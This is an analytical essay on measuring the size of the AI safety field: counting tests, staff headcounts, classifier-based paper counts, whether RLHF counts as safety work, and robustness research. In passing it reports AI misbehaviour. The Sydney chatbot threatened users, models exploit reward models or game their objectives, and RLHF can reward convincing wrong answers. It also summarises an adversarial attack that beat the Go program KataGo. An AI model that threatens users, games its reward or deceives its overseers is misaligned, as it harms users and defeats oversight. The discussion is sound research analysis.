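Ruth works at a nonprofit safety laboratory because she fears a catastrophe from advanced AI, and she says so in her paper. Omar, a PhD student, would have become a biologist if he didn't have the same fear, but he leaves advanced AI out of his paper because his reviewers might find it strange. Ingrid works on the problem because she likes it. Her team, at a company known for safety, exists only because the company worries about catastrophes, and her paper opens with the team's usual paragraph about them. Paul works for a carmaker that needs the defense for its cameras. Mei, at a university, mentions catastrophic risk because her funders ask for it, but she would have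 done the same work with a different grant.

| Test | Who counts | FTEs |
|---|---|---:|
| Content, if robustness is an accepted subject | All five | 5 |
| Purpose, as stated in the paper | Ruth, Ingrid, Mei | 3 |
| Purpose, from a candid interview | Ruth, Omar | 2 |
| Affiliation | Ruth, Ingrid | 2 |
| Counterfactual: would this person have done the work anyway? | Ruth, Omar, Ingrid | 3 |
| Counterfactual: would anyone have produced the result anyway? | Nobody | 0 |

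The content test must treat all five alike because their work is identical. If the estimator decided that robustness was not a safety subject, the first row would fall from five to zero, and neither Ruth nor Paul would be counted. The last row is zero because Paul's employer would have paid for the defense anyway. On this reading, Ruth's work stops counting because of something a carmaker does, which is roughly the objection Steinhardt raised.

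Equal totals can also hide disagreement about whom to count. The interview and the affiliation test both give two FTEs, but only Ruth is in both groups. Someone who compared only the totals would think the affiliation test had confirmed the interview result.

### Choosing a test

The right test depends on what the estimate is for. A government that wants to know how much research exists on a technical problem should judge work by its content, because Paul's defense works as well as Ruth's. A career adviser who wants to know how many people are committed to preventing AI catastrophes should judge work by its purpose, preferably as stated in interviews or a survey, since Ingrid and Mei may well be doing something else next year.

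For a donor, the most relevant question is which work would stop if people who worry about catastrophes stopped paying for it. This is the counterfactual test, applied to each person's or team's work. The stricter version, based on whether anyone would otherwise have produced the result, is useful for judging a single grant but too demanding for measuring a field. Counting by affiliation suits a quick estimate or a yearly series if the list of organizations stays the same or the estimator separately reports how much of any change comes from additions to the list.

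Most estimators mix the tests, as Riedel and Deibel did, because the evidence for the best test is hard to gather. It is easier to find candidates through known organizations, discard the obviously irrelevant ones by content, and consider motive only in close cases. Mixing also lets estimators use content to remove the capabilities research that affiliation would let in, and motive to avoid counting much of machine learning as safety work.

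How the estimator combines the tests can matter as much as which ones they choose. Of the five researchers, only Ruth counts if the rule requires acceptable content, a sincere safety motive and a safety employer, but all five count if any one of these is enough. An estimator who uses a mixed test should therefore record the result of each part for each item. The database's compilers did some of this by tagging papers from outside the 17 organizations, papers that failed the criteria and papers they found ambiguous, so that someone who disagreed with a decision could change it without starting again.

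## Sorting organizations and papers in practice

Someone compiling a database of about 930 items can record each decision about what counts as AI safety work. Someone sorting nearly two million articles has to leave most of those decisions to software, and someone counting staff often has to guess. The table compares four counts: the 2025 headcount, ETO's count of articles, a 2026 tracker of papers at machine-learning conferences, and the IAPS study of company papers.

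| Count | Where its compilers looked | How they decided | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 headcount | The web, for organizations | One person's estimates from websites | 1,109 FTEs |
| ETO, 2019–2024 | English-language AI articles worldwide | A classifier that imitates staff judgments | About 56,000 articles |
| Conference tracker, 2019–2026 | 55,794 papers at three conferences | A language model's reading of titles and abstracts | 2,328 papers |
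| Delaney and colleagues, January 2022 to July 2024 | Papers from three AI companies | Researchers' own reading | 80 papers |

### Listing organizations

The headcount began as a spreadsheet. Its author found organizations through web searches and Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports, then estimated each organization's staff from its website. An organization qualified if it focused on AGI safety or made a significant contribution to it. The technical list has 70 organizations and 645 FTEs, 620 of them at organizations that were still active in 2025. The non-technical list, which covers policy, governance and advocacy, has 45 organizations and 489 FTEs. The active total is 1,109, which the author rounded to 1,100.

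Websites show how many people an organization employs but rarely how much of their time goes to safety, so the author guessed the share for the non-technical organizations. An employee of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research center listed with 25 FTEs, replied that it covers a wide range of ethics and humanities topics and that perhaps a quarter of its work was relevant to the governance of transformative AI. That would reduce the entry to about six FTEs. The author agreed that some of the shares might be too high.

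The technical list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Deleting the smaller entry would lower the active technical total to 610 and deleting the larger would lower it to 580, so whoever corrects the list has to find out which figure is right. Other repetitions may be legitimate, because the entries could count different people. For example, Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, has 5 FTEs on the technical list and 20 on the other.

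The entries for large companies matter more. Across both lists, Google DeepMind has 40 FTEs, Anthropic 40 and OpenAI 25, for a total of 105. Glass.ai's count of 373 safety staff was more generous and included xAI, so the true gap is smaller than it looks. Still, replacing the 105 with Glass.ai's figure would raise the headcount by about a quarter, and xAI would be the only new organization.

An academic who works on technical safety objected, like 80,000 Hours, that the headcount measures the number of people at AI safety organizations rather than the size of the field. The academic expected it to miss more people, including university researchers, than it wrongly counts. The author accepted this and called the figure a proxy, giving the example of a language-model researcher who splits their time between ordinary benchmarks and new alignment methods. The academic replied that some of the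 missing researchers work on safety more or less full time.

A proxy can still be useful for measuring growth if it misses a steady proportion of the field. The author reports that technical FTEs have grown by 21% a year, but this figure may also be biased. The list gives each organization one size and one founding year. If the author drew the growth curve from the list alone, it counts 40 safety researchers at Anthropic in every year since 2021, which would make the early field look too large and its growth too slow. But a search in 2025 will more easily find organizations that still exist than small ones that closed years earlier, which would make growth look too fast.

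### Training a classifier on staff judgments

ETO wrote a definition and revised it over several rounds of testing on real articles. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its article database, staff then read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as AI safety or not. Other researchers independently marked 256 of the same articles and agreed with the first reader on 75% of them, so two people using the same written definition disagreed on about 64 articles. Any classifier trained on such judgments will reproduce some of this disagreement.

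Fewer than 3,000 examples is not many for training a classifier, so ETO used weak supervision. Staff wrote 83 simple rules, known as labeling functions, each of which can label an article as being about safety or not. Of these, 69 checked the publication date or looked for particular words or patterns in the title, abstract or place of publication. The other 14 depended on which group of similarly worded articles an article belonged to. ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74%, meaning that at least 74% of the labels they gave matched those on the hand-marked articles.

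No single rule had to be very good, because several usually voted on each article, about five on average. ETO used software to combine the votes into a "weak" label, a best guess that may be wrong, for each of the marked articles and 15,000 unmarked ones. It then trained a statistical model on the weak labels and tested it on hand-marked articles it had set aside. The model flagged 79.8% of the test articles that staff had marked as safety, and 73.1% of all the test articles it flagged had been marked as safety by staff. Finally, ETO ran the model on all the English-language AI articles in its database.

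The rules based on publication dates are a possible weakness. A recent date is fair evidence that an article is about AI safety, since most AI safety articles are recent. But if those rules influenced the final model, it may be more likely to classify an article from 2023 as AI safety than an identical one from 2015. Part of the growth that ETO reports would then come from the classifier.

ETO applies its safety classifier only to articles that a separate classifier has already identified as AI research, so it leaves out any safety article that the first classifier misses. ETO is part of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), whose paper *Identifying AI Research* compared several ways of finding AI papers and preferred a classifier trained on papers from arXiv, a website where scientists post their work. The alternatives missed more papers from important AI conferences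 and made far more errors among scientific preprints.

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* (2026) describes the latest edition of its figures, which covers 2019 to 2024. The edition's tables for AI as a whole list 459,932 articles by authors in China, or 25% of the total, which implies about 1.85 million AI articles. The roughly 56,000 safety articles would then make up about 3% of AI research, compared with ETO's own estimate of 2% in the two previous editions.

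The difference between 2% and 3% is not a reliable measure of growth, because the figures come from different editions of ETO's data. In the edition covering 2018–2023, 30% of about 45,000 safety articles had American authors, or roughly 13,500. The newest edition counts only 11,829, even though it replaces 2018 with 2024 and ETO shows American output growing by 66% between 2019 and 2024. American researchers almost certainly did not publish less. Between the editions, ETO improved its data on where authors work and updated its underlying sources. Yearly figures from a single edition are therefore a better measure of growth, although ETO warns that the most recent two years may be materially incomplete.

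Another ETO project sorted groups of related articles instead of single ones. *Who cares about trust?* identified 18 groups on trustworthy AI, containing 29,858 articles, and noted that this was close to the Almanac's total of about 30,000 safety articles at the time. ETO rightly called this a very rough comparison. The two totals cover different sets of articles, since privacy protection was one of the most prominent topics in the 18 groups, but ETO's definition of safety leaves out most privacy research.

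### Having a language model read every abstract

The conference tracker covers ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three of the main machine learning conferences. Its compilers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of every paper accepted from 2019 through ICML 2026. The model followed written instructions, so nobody had to label thousands of training examples. The compilers revised these instructions until the results seemed fair by their own criteria.

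The model put each paper in one of four classes: AI safety, which the compilers restrict to frontier systems and misalignment; truthfulness, reliability and explainable AI; ethics and fairness; and general capabilities. It put 2,328 of the 55,794 papers (4.2%) in the safety class. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to the paper on a seven-point scale.

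The overall figure of 4.2% is only about half the 2026 level, because safety papers' share of accepted papers has risen steeply. It was 0.3% in 2019 (9 of 2,701), 1.5% in 2023 (101 of 6,619) and 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979), even though NeurIPS 2026 had yet to take place.

An estimator with a broad definition would also want to include the second and third classes. The tracker's published summary gives a total only for safety, so the estimator would have to count the papers in those two classes from the public data files. The three classes outside safety contain 53,466 papers, and every 1% of them reclassified as safety would add 535 papers and raise the safety count by 23%.

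The border between the first two classes is also hard to draw. Interpretability is the largest safety topic, with 657 papers, but a paper on explaining a model's outputs could just as easily belong with explainable AI in the second class. The compilers call this boundary "inherently fuzzy" and publish their instructions and the model's reasoning for each paper, so readers can dispute individual decisions. They considered scoring papers by their relevance to existential risk but found that language models judged this poorly and that people sometimes disagreed.

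Between 2019 and 2024, the years that ETO also covers, the tracker includes 585 safety papers, or 1.9% of all accepted papers. ETO counts nearly a hundred times as many, with a share of about 3%. Most of the difference in counts arises because ETO searched the world's English-language literature, while the tracker covers three selective conferences and leaves out workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts. The tracker's compilers describe it as a picture of how safety research is entering mainstream AI research, not of the whole field.

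### Reviewing company papers one by one

Delaney and colleagues looked through the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and searched arXiv for papers with safety-related terms in the title and a first author at one of the companies. There were few enough papers that they could judge the relevance of each one themselves from its title and abstract, reading further when in doubt. They put each paper in the single category that fitted it best, then used a language model to check their choices and changed some as a result.

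This study has two published totals. The earlier version, which Delaney and colleagues summarize on their institute's website, lists 61 papers in eight categories and leaves three categories empty. The corrected version of September 25, 2024 lists 80 papers in nine categories and leaves two empty. Both versions use the same inclusion rule. The total rose by 31% after the correction of an error in the code that had left out relevant papers from arXiv. The ninth category is probably the one for demonstrations of deceptive AI, since it contains only one paper.

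The faulty version was unreliable on how much companies publish, but the correction barely affected the conclusions about what they neglect. Both versions name the same three neglected areas: interactions between AI systems, demonstrations of misbehavior, and systems that are safe by design.

The corrected version still missed some papers. In *IAPS*, a LessWrong forum post sharing the study, Stein-Perlman (2024) called counting papers crude because it ignores their quality and can miss valuable research in other formats. Arthur Conmy estimated in the comments that the dataset lacked about half of Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a model. He listed three missing papers, two more that would qualify on a looser reading, and two blog posts he considered as good as the Anthropic updates in the dataset.

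Oscar Delaney replied that most of the missing DeepMind papers had none of the search terms in their titles and were not linked from the company's website. He declined to add them because doing so only for DeepMind would make the companies harder to compare. He counted the Anthropic updates because Anthropic called them papers on its website, and he preferred to let each company decide what a paper was.

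Delaney had good reason not to make a correction for only one company, but using the same search for all three does not guarantee a fair comparison. A company that lists everything on its website and gives its papers plain titles will appear to do more safety research than one that does neither. Widening the search for all three companies would give a better estimate of total output. The omissions may also affect later work. *Real World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moore and colleagues, 2025) drew on the dataset for Anthropic and OpenAI papers in its collection of 9,439 papers on generative AI, though it also used a large open database that may have filled some of the gaps.

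### Why rare categories are easy to overcount

Missing papers make a count too low, but automatic sorting often makes it too high, even when the classifier is quite accurate. Suppose 200 of 10,000 papers are about safety, and a classifier finds 90% of them but wrongly flags 3% of the others. It would count 180 safety papers and 294 others, for a total of 474.

| | Safety papers | Other papers | Total |
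|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged as safety | 180 | 294 | **474** |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,506 | 9,526 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

Of 10,000 papers, the classifier labels 474 as safety papers, more than twice the true number, and 62% of those 474 are not about safety. It still classifies 97% of all the papers correctly. It overcounts because the other papers outnumber safety papers by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more false positives than there are safety papers. To avoid overcounting, it would have to mislabel fewer than about one in 490 of the other papers. If half of the 10,000 papers were about safety, the same classifier would slightly undercount them, labeling 4,650 as safety papers instead of 5,000.

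The general formula is:

reported count = (true count × share found) + (other papers × share wrongly flagged)

False positives also make growth look slower. If the number of safety papers doubled from 200 to 400 while the total stayed at 10,000, the reported count would rise by only 37%, from 474 to 648. This might partly explain why safety stayed at around 2% of AI research in ETO's earlier editions while its share at the conferences grew rapidly. ETO's broader definition could also explain the difference, because it includes research on fairness and explaining outputs, which was already well established. The difference is therefore not evidence of a faulty classifier.

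An estimator who knows both error rates can reverse the formula to recover the true count, but the result is very sensitive to the share of other papers that the classifier wrongly flags. An estimator who assumed 2% instead of 3% would correct 474 to 311, and one who assumed 4% would correct it to 86.

ETO's count is open to the same uncertainty. Suppose its classifier finds 79.8% of safety articles in the AI literature, as it did in the test. If it also wrongly flags 1% of other AI articles, a reported share of 3% means a true share of about 2.5%. If it wrongly flags 2%, the true share is about 1.3%. In the test, 73.1% of the articles it flagged were about safety. With a reported share of 3%, that figure would hold for the whole literature only if the classifier wrongly flagged about 0.8% of other articles.

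The real rate could be higher or lower. ETO took some of the marked articles from conferences and workshops relevant to safety, so safety articles were probably more common among them than in AI research generally. This makes flags look more reliable than they would be elsewhere. But the non-safety articles from those meetings were probably harder to tell apart from safety research than, say, an ordinary speech recognition paper, so the classifier may make fewer mistakes on the rest of the literature.

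The conference tracker's early results suggest a limit on this kind of error. The tracker flagged only 9 of 2,701 papers in 2019, so even if all nine were mistakes, it wrongly flagged about 0.3% of papers. At that rate, fewer than 40 of the 999 papers it flagged in 2026 would be mistakes. The rate may have risen since 2019, because many more papers now deal with language models and mention harmful outputs in passing, but it would have to rise about tenfold for mistakes to make up a third of the 2026 count.

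The tracker's counts are less reliable for its smallest topics. It lists nine papers on control, meaning ways to use an AI system safely even if it is working against its users, and five on deliberately building misaligned models to study them. If the language model had wrongly put just 1% of the other safety papers under control, it would have added 23 papers, more than the nine reported. The counts are good evidence that both topics are rare at the three conferences, but not that control is nearly twice as common as the other.

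The simplest check is to read a random sample of the flagged papers by hand. In the example, a sample of 100 should contain about 38 safety papers, which would show that only about 180 of the 474 belong. Measuring what the classifier missed is harder, because a sample of 500 unflagged papers would contain only about one on safety. Outsiders can do the first check on ETO's work because ETO's *Documentation* for a companion dataset links to public safety labels for individual articles in OpenAlex, an open catalog of research. Readers would still disagree about some articles, as ETO's own staff did, so it makes sense to have two people read each one and to report how the estimate changes depending on whose judgments are used.

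## RLHF and other safety research that improves products

Research that makes a model both safer and easier to sell can be hard to classify, even for careful readers. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model toward outputs that people prefer. Researchers worried about advanced AI did much of the early work on it, and it later helped turn language models into popular products. Interpretability, scalable oversight (supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors) and instruction-following raise the same problem. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the conference tracker, 457 are on alignment training, the topic closest to RLHF, and 657 are on interpretability. Whether to count those two topics as safety work therefore affects almost half of the total.

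### How RLHF works

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. If asked a question at this stage, it may respond with more questions, because many texts contain lists of questions. In the next stage, called post-training, developers usually train the model to imitate good answers and then apply RLHF, which has three steps.

The model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. This works because, as *What Is AI Safety?* points out, people already find it easier to judge an answer to a complex language task than to write a good one.

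Once they have enough of these comparisons, developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict people's choices. It gives each answer a score, and the gap between two scores determines the prediction:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if A scores one point higher, and 88% if A scores two points higher. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the recorded choices as closely as possible.

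In the last step the language model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with, so the algorithm looks for the highest value of:

average score − β × distance from the starting model

The distance measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they give to the same answers, and β sets the weight of the penalty. Without the penalty, training can produce strange text that scores highly but that no person would like.

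RLHF treats safety and usefulness the same way at every step. One person prefers a refusal over instructions for making a poison, another prefers a clear soup recipe over a rambling one, and both choices are used to train the same reward model. The same staff, software and training runs therefore make the model less harmful and more useful. Delaney and colleagues consider usefulness the largest benefit of RLHF to companies, because it makes a model respond to the user's request instead of merely continuing the text.

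### Reasons for and against counting it

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. He had wanted to get a simple way of training on human judgments working first, so that researchers could tackle harder cases, where people struggle to tell whether an answer is good. Several proposals for those cases reuse the components of RLHF.

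Early RLHF therefore counts as safety work when research is classified by its purpose. It also counts under most broad definitions based on content, because it reduces harmful outputs. Delaney and colleagues consider RLHF, and a variant in which an AI system judges the outputs, reasonably effective at keeping chatbots from giving offensive answers. They say both may also help prevent hate speech and advice on committing crimes.

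People who would not count RLHF as safety work argue that it made chatbots commercially viable and that companies would now use it for that reason alone. They also worry that it hides failures without removing them. A reward model learns to predict human approval, so if people cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing wrong one, both will score well and training will not favor the correct one.

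Christiano answered that developers can still train models without RLHF to study the faults it might hide. He also thought RLHF made it easier to produce realistic examples of a model misleading the people who judge it. The worry about hidden failures is a poor reason to exclude all RLHF from an estimate, since research can be about safety even if it fails. It is a better reason to leave routine RLHF out of a narrow count, which focuses on very capable systems, because people will have the most trouble judging those systems' answers.

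Christiano, the best-known defender of RLHF, does not regard every improvement to it as alignment work. He wants each project to address a serious failure, such as a model giving bad answers that its overseers cannot easily check. By that standard, he would probably not count everyone on a company's post-training team as doing alignment work.

### Would companies have done it anyway?

Much of the argument in the comments on Christiano's post was about ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He estimated that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, and attributed at least half of that effect to RLHF. He also doubted that other companies had been about to do the same. Anthropic was the only other laboratory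 he could name with its own RLHF system, and many of its staff had come from OpenAI.

Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public had not noticed how much models had improved since GPT-3. He expected that training on good example conversations, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect. He also thought John Schulman's team, which built ChatGPT, would have arrived at RLHF or something equally good without him. Habryka did not accept this as independent evidence, because Schulman cared about safety too.

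The best available comparison was between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI trained the older one to imitate the answers that reviewers had rated highest, and the newer one using a reward model. Christiano had seen tests that showed a real but modest improvement, but other commenters noted that OpenAI might also have changed the training data. Some people also use "RLHF" for any training on human ratings, which would include the older model, so the comparison is little help in estimating how much human feedback contributed overall.

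Habryka later pointed to Sydney, the persona of a Microsoft chatbot that threatened users in early 2023. Another writer had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF, and Habryka called the result "economically unviable". One commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. Even if Habryka was right, RLHF could still count as safety work. Sydney was hard to sell largely because it threatened users, so RLHF's commercial value would have come partly from preventing harm.

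Christiano guessed that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks. Both figures are for ChatGPT as a whole, and they bear on whether the work on RLHF did damage. Oddly, under the counterfactual test, part of Christiano's defense of RLHF is a reason not to count it, and Habryka's criticism is a reason to count it. Christiano said that others would have developed it anyway, while Habryka thought they would have taken much longer.

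Another critic argued that Christiano's contribution was "net-neutral" at best if others would have done the work anyway. Christiano replied that most scientific contributions make something happen sooner, and that this matters a lot. A counterfactual test therefore needs a time limit. Early RLHF may pass if the estimator asks whether companies would have done the same work within a year, but fail if the limit is ten years.

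The answer also depends on when the work took place. Critch scored research areas by neglect, meaning how far technical progress falls short of what he thinks is needed. He gave preference learning, the area that includes RLHF, 5 out of 10 for 2015 and 1 for 2020, and predicted 0 for 2030. Interpretability's scores for the same years were 8, 6 and 2. An estimator who counted only neglected research would gradually drop people who had worked on RLHF since 2015, so a growth series should show how many people were dropped for this reason.

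### Interpretability, oversight and instruction-following

The commercial case for interpretability is weaker. Delaney and colleagues expected in 2024 that it would do little for a company's reputation with customers, though impressive results might help with hiring. They thought it could make models more useful indirectly, because developers can more easily improve a system they understand. Interpretability might also help a company comply with rules that require it to explain automated decisions. These predictions are based on reasoning rather than measured product improvements.

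Delaney and colleagues found that most of the interpretability papers in their study came from Anthropic, and they suggest that this may reflect the company's values and history more than ordinary commercial incentives. A company with no interest in catastrophic risk would probably still do some interpretability research, but the concentration at Anthropic suggests it would do less. Excluding all interpretability research as product research would therefore remove a lot of work that companies have little immediate commercial reason to do.

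Scalable oversight includes methods at very different stages of development. In debate, a model defends its answer against challenges from another system, often a copy of itself. A person who could not have checked the answer alone then decides which side won. Delaney and colleagues considered debate too undeveloped to help the products of 2024, whereas companies could already use AI systems to judge answers against written principles. They expected companies to concentrate on the methods that would benefit them soonest.

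Christiano admitted in the comments that he had been too optimistic about debate and related methods. He had expected them to produce interesting results with models about a hundredth of the size they turned out to need. He saw this as the best argument that early RLHF work had achieved little, because researchers could have waited for companies to develop RLHF and worked on something else. If debate becomes good enough to improve a product, estimators will have to decide whether to count it as safety work, as they do with RLHF.

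Instruction-following is harder to defend as safety work. It fits the usual meaning of alignment, but a model that follows instructions well may also follow harmful ones. An estimator can judge a project by the instructions it covers. Getting a model to stop when its operator tells it to is clearly relevant to safety, but getting it to keep to a word limit barely is.

Research that makes AI systems both safer and more capable may also be harder to find. Delaney and colleagues note that a company may not want to publish such work because competitors could copy it. They consider interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish. Counts of papers may therefore overstate interpretability's share of companies' safety research and miss some of the post-training research that a headcount would include.

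### Where companies put the staff

Company organization charts do not cleanly separate the two kinds of work. Johannes Heidecke was OpenAI's head of safety systems until 2026. His responsibilities included alignment, evaluations of dangerous capabilities and reward systems based on written rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*. Rule-based rewards can supplement or replace the reward model's score in the last step of RLHF, so some of OpenAI's safety staff were working on post-training.

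People outside safety teams also work on how models behave. In August 2025, OpenAI moved its Model Behavior team, about 14 researchers who shaped how its models interact with people, into the larger Post Training team, according to a TechCrunch article that also appeared in Ammon News as *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*. Anyone who had counted the 14 as safety staff would then have had to identify them within a team whose main job was to improve the models.

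In July 2026 OpenAI put its safety teams under a new vice president of research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, wrote to staff that faster training and shorter release cycles had made safety work harder to coordinate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026). He also said that integration would give safety staff an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. The Next Web reported critics' objection that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay a product. A headcount does not measure that influence, but an estimator who counted only safety teams separate from research would have recorded a drop to zero safety staff at OpenAI, even if nobody's work had changed.

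A knowledgeable insider can count people by the work they do rather than by team. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. His count probably fits a narrow definition of safety work better than a list of team members would. However, outsiders cannot check it, and it would be out of date as soon as people moved.

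### Four rules for a post-training team

Suppose a company has a post-training team of 100 full-time staff. Of these, 56 work on helpfulness, including instruction-following, writing style and coding. Another 16 work on harm avoidance, such as getting the model to refuse requests for weapons, and 8 work on scalable oversight. The other 20 build reward models and run the training for everyone else.

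| Rule | How the estimator applies it | FTEs |
|---|---|---:|
| Include all | Everyone trains the model toward what people want | 100 |
| Exclude all | The team's main purpose is to improve a product | 0 |
| Count only harm avoidance | Only the staff assigned to it | 16 |
| Credit a fraction | Harm avoidance, oversight and 30% of the shared staff | 30 |

The 30% in the last row is the share of the 80 people not on shared tasks who work on harm avoidance or oversight (24 of 80). The estimator credits the same share of the 20 shared staff, or 6 people, to safety, for a total of 16 + 8 + 6 = 30.

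Including everyone is simple, and it fits a definition of safety as getting AI systems to do what people want. But it also counts the people who improve the model's jokes, and if the company hires 50 more of them because the product is selling well, its safety staff will appear to have grown by half. Excluding everyone prevents this but leaves out 16 people whose whole job is to stop the model from causing harm. It would also remove researchers from the count when a company moved them from a separate safety team to post-training.

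Counting only harm-avoidance work is easier to defend, but it is not always clear which work belongs in that category. For example, someone who reduces unnecessary refusals makes the product more pleasant to use and also helps decide which requests the model should refuse. The rule also excludes the oversight researchers, whose work may matter more for advanced systems than most of the harm-avoidance staff's work. Including them brings the count to 24.

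Crediting a fraction comes closest to describing how the team spends its time, but the result depends on how the estimator divides the shared work. If only 10% of the comparisons concerned harm or oversight, an estimator using that figure would credit 2 of the shared staff instead of 6, for a total of 26. An outsider who knew nothing about the team might credit half of everyone and report 50. A fraction based on staff assignments or time records is much better than one based on an impression that the work is "partly safety".

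A donor who counts only the work that would stop if nobody cared about safety might get a lower figure than any of these except zero. Suppose the company would keep 12 of its 16 harm-avoidance staff to protect its reputation, but would drop all its work on oversight. The donor would count the other 4 harm-avoidance staff and the 8 oversight staff, for a total of 12. The shared staff would not count because the product needs them anyway.

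For most purposes, it is best to count harm avoidance and oversight in full and report the shared staff separately. An estimator who doesn't know what a team's members do should give the totals with and without the team. Three teams like this one would add between 0 and 300 FTEs to the 2025 headcount of about 1,100, or up to 27%, if none of their members were already counted.

The choice matters even more for papers. The next table shows how different treatments of alignment training and interpretability would change the conference tracker's count.

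| Treatment | Safety papers | Share of all accepted papers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Count both topics in full | 2,328 | 4.2% |
| Exclude alignment training | 1,871 | 3.4% |
| Give both topics half credit | 1,771 | 3.2% |
| Exclude both topics | 1,214 | 2.2% |

The last row is probably too strict, because the tracker had already separated these 1,114 papers from those on general capabilities. Some of them may be ordinary product research that mentions alignment in its abstract. Half credit is a placeholder until someone reads a sample of papers from each topic, since the right share for interpretability could easily differ from the share for alignment training.

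## Robustness, security and reliability research

Customers want AI systems that don't break, so counting research on preventing failures raises some of the same problems as counting RLHF. At least four kinds of work are called "robustness", "security" or "reliability", and some are more closely related to safety than others.

Adversarial robustness concerns inputs designed to make a model fail. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) gives the example of small stickers that make a vision system mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. Robustness to changed conditions concerns unplanned failures, such as when a speech recognizer trained on clean recordings does badly in a noisy room. Security covers attempts to steal or tamper with a model, its training data or the computers it runs on. For example, someone who stole a model's weights, the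 numbers it learned in training, could run a copy. Ordinary reliability is a system's ability to do its normal job correctly. A chatbot that gives wrong medical advice because of gaps in its training data is unreliable, even if nobody attacked it and the question was common.

### A founding topic of the field

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues tried to turn general worries about AI into problems that researchers could start on at once. They described five problems related to accidents, meaning harmful behavior that a system's designers did not intend. Four are avoiding side effects, preventing systems from gaming their objectives, supervising them when human feedback is expensive, and letting them explore safely. The fifth is robustness to distributional shift, a difference between the conditions a system was trained for and those it meets in use. For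 example, an office-cleaning robot that has never seen a pet might try to wash one with soap.

Amodei and colleagues want a model in new conditions to perform well most of the time and to detect when it is performing badly, so that it can act cautiously or request human input. The speech recognizer in the noisy room often transcribes poorly and assigns high confidence to its errors.

The paper's five problems do not include attacks. Security appears near the end, in a list of related topics that also includes privacy, fairness and transparency. The paper is therefore good support for counting work on changed conditions, but weaker support for counting the much larger literature on attacks. The five problems would also be a poor boundary for the whole field, because excluding the related topics would leave out most interpretability research.

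Work on changed conditions is hard to count because its methods are so general. Suppose 10% of a speech recognizer's training recordings are noisy, but 50% of the recordings in use will be. Developers can correct for this by weighting each type of training recording:

weight = share of that type in use / share of that type in training

Each noisy recording then counts five times (0.5 / 0.1) and each quiet one about 0.56 times (0.5 / 0.9). The correction assumes that the relationship between inputs and right answers stays the same, which Amodei and colleagues call very strong and untestable. An advertiser whose customers have changed can use the same method.

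Toner and Acharya left "distributional shift" out of their search terms because researchers use it in so many areas of machine learning. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) calls the topic "inherently linked to AI safety", citing malfunctions in self-driving cars and errors in clinical systems. That is reasonable under a broad definition, but counting every paper that uses the term would include a lot of ordinary statistics.

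### Why safeguards have to withstand attack

Most plans for making advanced AI safe rely on other AI systems to train or check the main one. FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that these plans fail if the main system can exploit weaknesses in these other systems.

The reward model in RLHF is such a helper. If it gives a high score to some gibberish, training will tend to push the main system toward producing it, even though nobody intends an attack. In its subjective ratings, FAR.AI considered the risk of exploitation high for RLHF and scalable oversight, because both reward the main system for exploiting its helper. It considered the risk lower for tools that only audit a finished model, because the model gets no direct reward for exploiting them.

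The best evidence in FAR.AI's argument comes from the board game Go. Its researchers trained an opponent to beat the program KataGo, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. The opponent won 97% of its games against a version that plays better than any human. Letting KataGo search through more possible moves made it harder to beat, but a later opponent still won 76% of games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. About 2,000 are enough for strongly superhuman play.

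FAR.AI acknowledged that results in Go may not apply elsewhere. But it had chosen Go because it expected the programs to be unusually hard to exploit, since their main purpose is to withstand an opponent. The result is therefore good evidence that making systems very capable does not by itself make them robust. FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, a 45% chance that they solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never do.

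### Objections to the literature on adversarial examples

Much of the published research studies image classifiers rather than reward models or Go programs, and it lets the attacker change each picture only slightly, within a fixed limit. FAR.AI described one of the best defenses of the time, which guaranteed correct answers on 77.8% of test pictures if the changes were extremely small. The figure fell to 54.6% when the limit was three times as large, even though the changes were still invisible to people. Real attackers can also rotate a picture or stick a patch on an object, so a defense against invisible changes may not stop them.

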